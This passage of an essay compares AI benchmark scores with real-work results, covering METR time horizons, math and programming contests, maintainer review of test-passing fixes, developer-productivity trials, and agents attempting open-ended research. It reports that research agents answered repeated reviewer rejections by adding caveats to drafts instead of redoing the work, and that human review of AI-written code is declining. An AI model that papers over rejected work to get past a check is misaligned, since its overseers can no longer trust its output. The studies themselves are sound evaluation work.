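A model's horizon is the length of task, measured by the time a person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. Its success rate follows the Elo curve, with the task as the opponent and the logarithm of the task's length as the opponent's strength. With a slope of 1, a model with a four-hour horizon would succeed at 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks. The model may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

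METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon doubled nearly six times in those 29 months, or about once every five months. The doubling time was about 196 days over the full series since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024.

A forecast depends heavily on the choice of period. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold. A correction that METR made in March 2026 matters much less. It lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, which is about a month of progress at the faster rate.

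Time has an advantage over a percentage because an hour means the same on every task list, but a model's time horizon still depends on the list. METR's tasks are mostly in software and related technical work, and can be scored automatically. A list of nursing tasks, for example, would give a different horizon for the same model. The horizon also depends on who was timed, since someone who already knows a program can fix it much faster than an equally skilled newcomer.

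The scale also has too few long tasks to measure the longest time horizons reliably. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To locate a model's time horizon, testers need tasks both shorter and longer than it, including many that the model fails.

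Suppose a list has ten tasks of 16 hours and nothing longer, and the slope is 1. A model that solves five of the ten has a horizon of 16 hours. The formula gives 37 hours for a model that solves seven and 11 hours for one that solves four. Luck alone could easily produce differences of that size. The time horizon therefore also has a form of saturation, which can occur before any model reaches 100 percent.

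### Live contests

Contests with new problems every year avoid some of these faults. No model can have trained on the problems beforehand, and many motivated people attempt them on the same day, which gives a large human baseline. Organisers also check the problems carefully, because contestants complain about errors.

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points out of 42 in 2024 and 35 in 2025, the minimum for a gold medal. OpenAI also announced a score of 35 in 2025. Google DeepMind's systems also improved in ways the scores don't measure. In 2024, people had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the system took up to three days to solve some of them. In 2025, the system read the problems in English and worked within the students' time limit.

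The 2025 final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) gave teams of three students five hours to solve twelve problems. The best team solved eleven. OpenAI reported that its models had solved all twelve, and Google DeepMind reported that its own had solved ten. The answers were judged by the same standard, but each student team shared one computer, while the companies could use as many as they liked.

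People were still ahead in one contest that summer. The heuristic event at the 2025 world finals of AtCoder, a Japanese programming site, gave contestants ten hours to find the best solution they could to a single optimisation problem. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer, came first and OpenAI's program came second. Unlike a score of twelve out of twelve, the winning score left room for later machines to improve on it, because the problem had no known perfect answer.

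These contests all set new problems, but of a familiar kind. Each problem statement contains everything a contestant needs, and the judges have a settled way to mark the answer. Companies can also train models on decades of past problems written in the same style.

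## Test scores compared with results in real work

Contest problems come with everything a solver needs, which is seldom true of problems at work. Programming is the best field for checking whether higher test scores lead to better results in real work, because researchers have measured both. There is also a little evidence from AI research.

Real work might improve less than test scores because the test leaves out part of the job, or because other steps, such as checking the work, limit how much gets finished. People may also use the tool badly, or the model in the study may be out of date by the time anyone reads the results. A high score overstates what the model can do if the test leaves out half the job, but the score may be accurate if overworked reviewers are holding up the work.

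### Passing the tests and getting the code accepted

In a real open-source project, a bug fix that passes SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests would also have to satisfy the maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes go in. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 fixes by AI models as if deciding whether to accept them. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted, without being told which fixes were written by AI.

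The maintainers accepted only about 68 percent of the human fixes, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68 to allow for inconsistent reviewing. Even after this adjustment, the acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic scores. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

Some of the rejected fixes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which matters to the people who maintain the code. Others broke something else or didn't fix the bug. The benchmark therefore leaves out part of a programmer's job. But the models had only one try, while a human programmer can usually revise a fix after hearing the reviewer's objections. METR also thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. The benchmark's faulty tests can also make models look worse than they are.

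It is less clear whether the gap is growing. METR estimated that acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score. For models that were the best available when they came out, the estimated difference was only 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, so it could easily be zero. The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

### Speed with and without AI

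In early 2025, the best models could fix 40 to 52 percent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified on their own. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR to test whether such models save programmers time. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they already worked on. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI.

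The programmers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (95 percent confidence interval, 2 to 39 percent). Before starting, they had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed that it had cut the time by 20 percent. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of nearly 40 percent.

The programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. Many said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about the project. The programmers accepted fewer than 44 percent of its suggestions and spent about 9 percent of their time checking and cleaning up its output. A benchmark score doesn't show how a model compares with someone who knows the code this well.

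Inexperience with the tools is a less convincing explanation for the slowdown. Only 44 percent of the programmers had used Cursor, the main AI tool in the trial, before, but AI slowed them about as much as it slowed the others. The trial had only sixteen programmers, though, so comparisons between subgroups are weak evidence.

Results depend heavily on the task. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) describes a trial in which programmers had to write a web server as quickly as possible. Becker and colleagues report a 56 percent speedup in that trial but note that the task was very basic and that the AI had probably seen many similar programs in training.

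METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that AI now reduced the returning programmers' time by 18 percent, with an interval from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. For the new recruits, the reduction was 4 percent, with an interval from a 15 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase.

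These figures are probably too low, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Suppose ten tasks each take 10 hours without AI, and AI cuts two of them to 2 hours each but doesn't help with the rest. The total falls from 100 hours to 84, a saving of 16 percent. If the programmer holds back those two tasks, the experiment will find no saving.

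Asking people how much AI helps them avoids this problem, but their answers may be far too high. In a May survey by METR (2026), the median respondent estimated that AI made them three times as fast. Respondents thought it had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. Around that time, the programmers in the first trial were slower with AI but believed they were faster. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew about that result.

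### More code than finished software

Programmers usually submit their work as pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague reviews before they go into the shared code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company set a target of doubling accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

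The average active developer's monthly pull requests more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use it with the change among coworkers whose use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is a 46 percent increase. Two other methods gave average gains of about 14 and 18 percent, neither significant at the usual 5 percent level. He and colleagues argue that those methods understate a gain that grows with use, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

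The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automatic reviewers took over much of the work. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes afterwards, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but that measure would not show whether code is slowly becoming harder to maintain.

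Review limited what the company could do with the extra code, and would have done so however good the model was. He and colleagues also found a gain of 44 percent in newer projects but 12 percent in those from before 2022, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. This difference fits the slowdown that Becker and colleagues found in old, large projects.

Human review may be declining elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in open-source AI projects, people reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap, so a few very active accounts might be responsible for it.

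Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured several stages of software production. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and matched those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table gives their estimates for developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer and agents that work alone:

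| Output | Multiple of the level expected without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions of a program) | 1.3 |

Part of the drop from the first row may just mean that AI writes long-winded code. But even commits rose by 180 percent and releases by only 30. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines material from the previous stage with human work. They estimate that neither can easily replace the other. If the amount of human work stays the same, their estimate gives:

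output multiple = (θ / A³ + 1 − θ)^(−1/3)

Here A is the multiple by which the incoming material grows, and θ is the percentage by which output rises when it grows by 1 percent. If θ is 0.5, tripling the code raises the next stage's output by 24 percent, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26 percent.

Demirer and colleagues checked four online marketplaces and found that new apps became more common in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them.

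Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, estimated that AI writes 29 percent of the functions (small blocks of code) that American programmers produce in Python. The accompanying data set, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), puts the resulting increase in code contributions at 3.6 percent. AI can write a large share of the code while adding much less to the total, because programmers would have written much of it anyway.

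### Research questions without an automatic score

AI agents have beaten human experts at some research tasks that a program can score, such as making a small language model train faster. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents research questions whose answers had no automatic score. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data.

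For each of two questions, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to produce a paper. The original authors reviewed the two papers as they would conference submissions and scored them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did the engineering themselves, apart from a bug in the harness that the researchers had to fix. They repaired faulty computing setups, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Nine of the eleven study collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

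The agents were much worse at deciding what to do. They began with sensible ideas, similar to what the authors first tried, but dropped them after small experiments on hand-picked or artificial data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. When their own AI reviewer repeatedly rejected their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of starting again. Both spent less than half of their model budget.

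A poor harness could have caused some of this, so Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. The model used up its budget in just over two days but made many of the same mistakes. The gap most likely exists because automatically scored tasks leave out much of the judgment that research needs, such as knowing when an approach has failed.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI had written what they were reading. They may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. I would also want to see how another human researcher did with the same question and six days, because the original authors had spent months on their papers. Still, the scores weren't close to acceptance, and the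 unspent budgets suggest that a shortage of resources wasn't the main problem.

### Do real-work measurements come too late?

People who trust the test scores can reply that studies of real work cover older models and make AI look weaker than it is. Several of these results support that reply. The programmers in METR's first trial used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now several generations old. METR's second trial probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most.

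The full benefits of AI can take months to appear. At the company He and colleagues studied, developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI, but had roughly doubled after nine months. A study of the first few weeks would have missed most of that gain. The company was unusually favourable to AI and did not limit how much its developers could use the tools, so He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

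The reply is weaker against the two studies that judged the models' own output. Slow reviewers and unskilled users can't explain why maintainers would reject code that passed the tests, or why the agents abandoned their best research ideas. The models in these studies may also be out of date, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment with other models, including Claude Opus 5. But a higher test score wouldn't show that a newer model had overcome these weaknesses, since the tests didn't detect them.

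Real-work measurements can also overstate performance. Counts of commits and pull requests rise when people produce more code, whether or not anyone needs it.

Better models seem to have brought larger gains. Demirer and colleagues found that each generation of tools added to coding activity and that the effects followed the timing of major model releases. But they couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of growing experience with the tools. When they added a made-up August 2025 model release to their analysis, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Randomly assigning programmers an older or newer model would help separate the two effects, but none of these studies did that.
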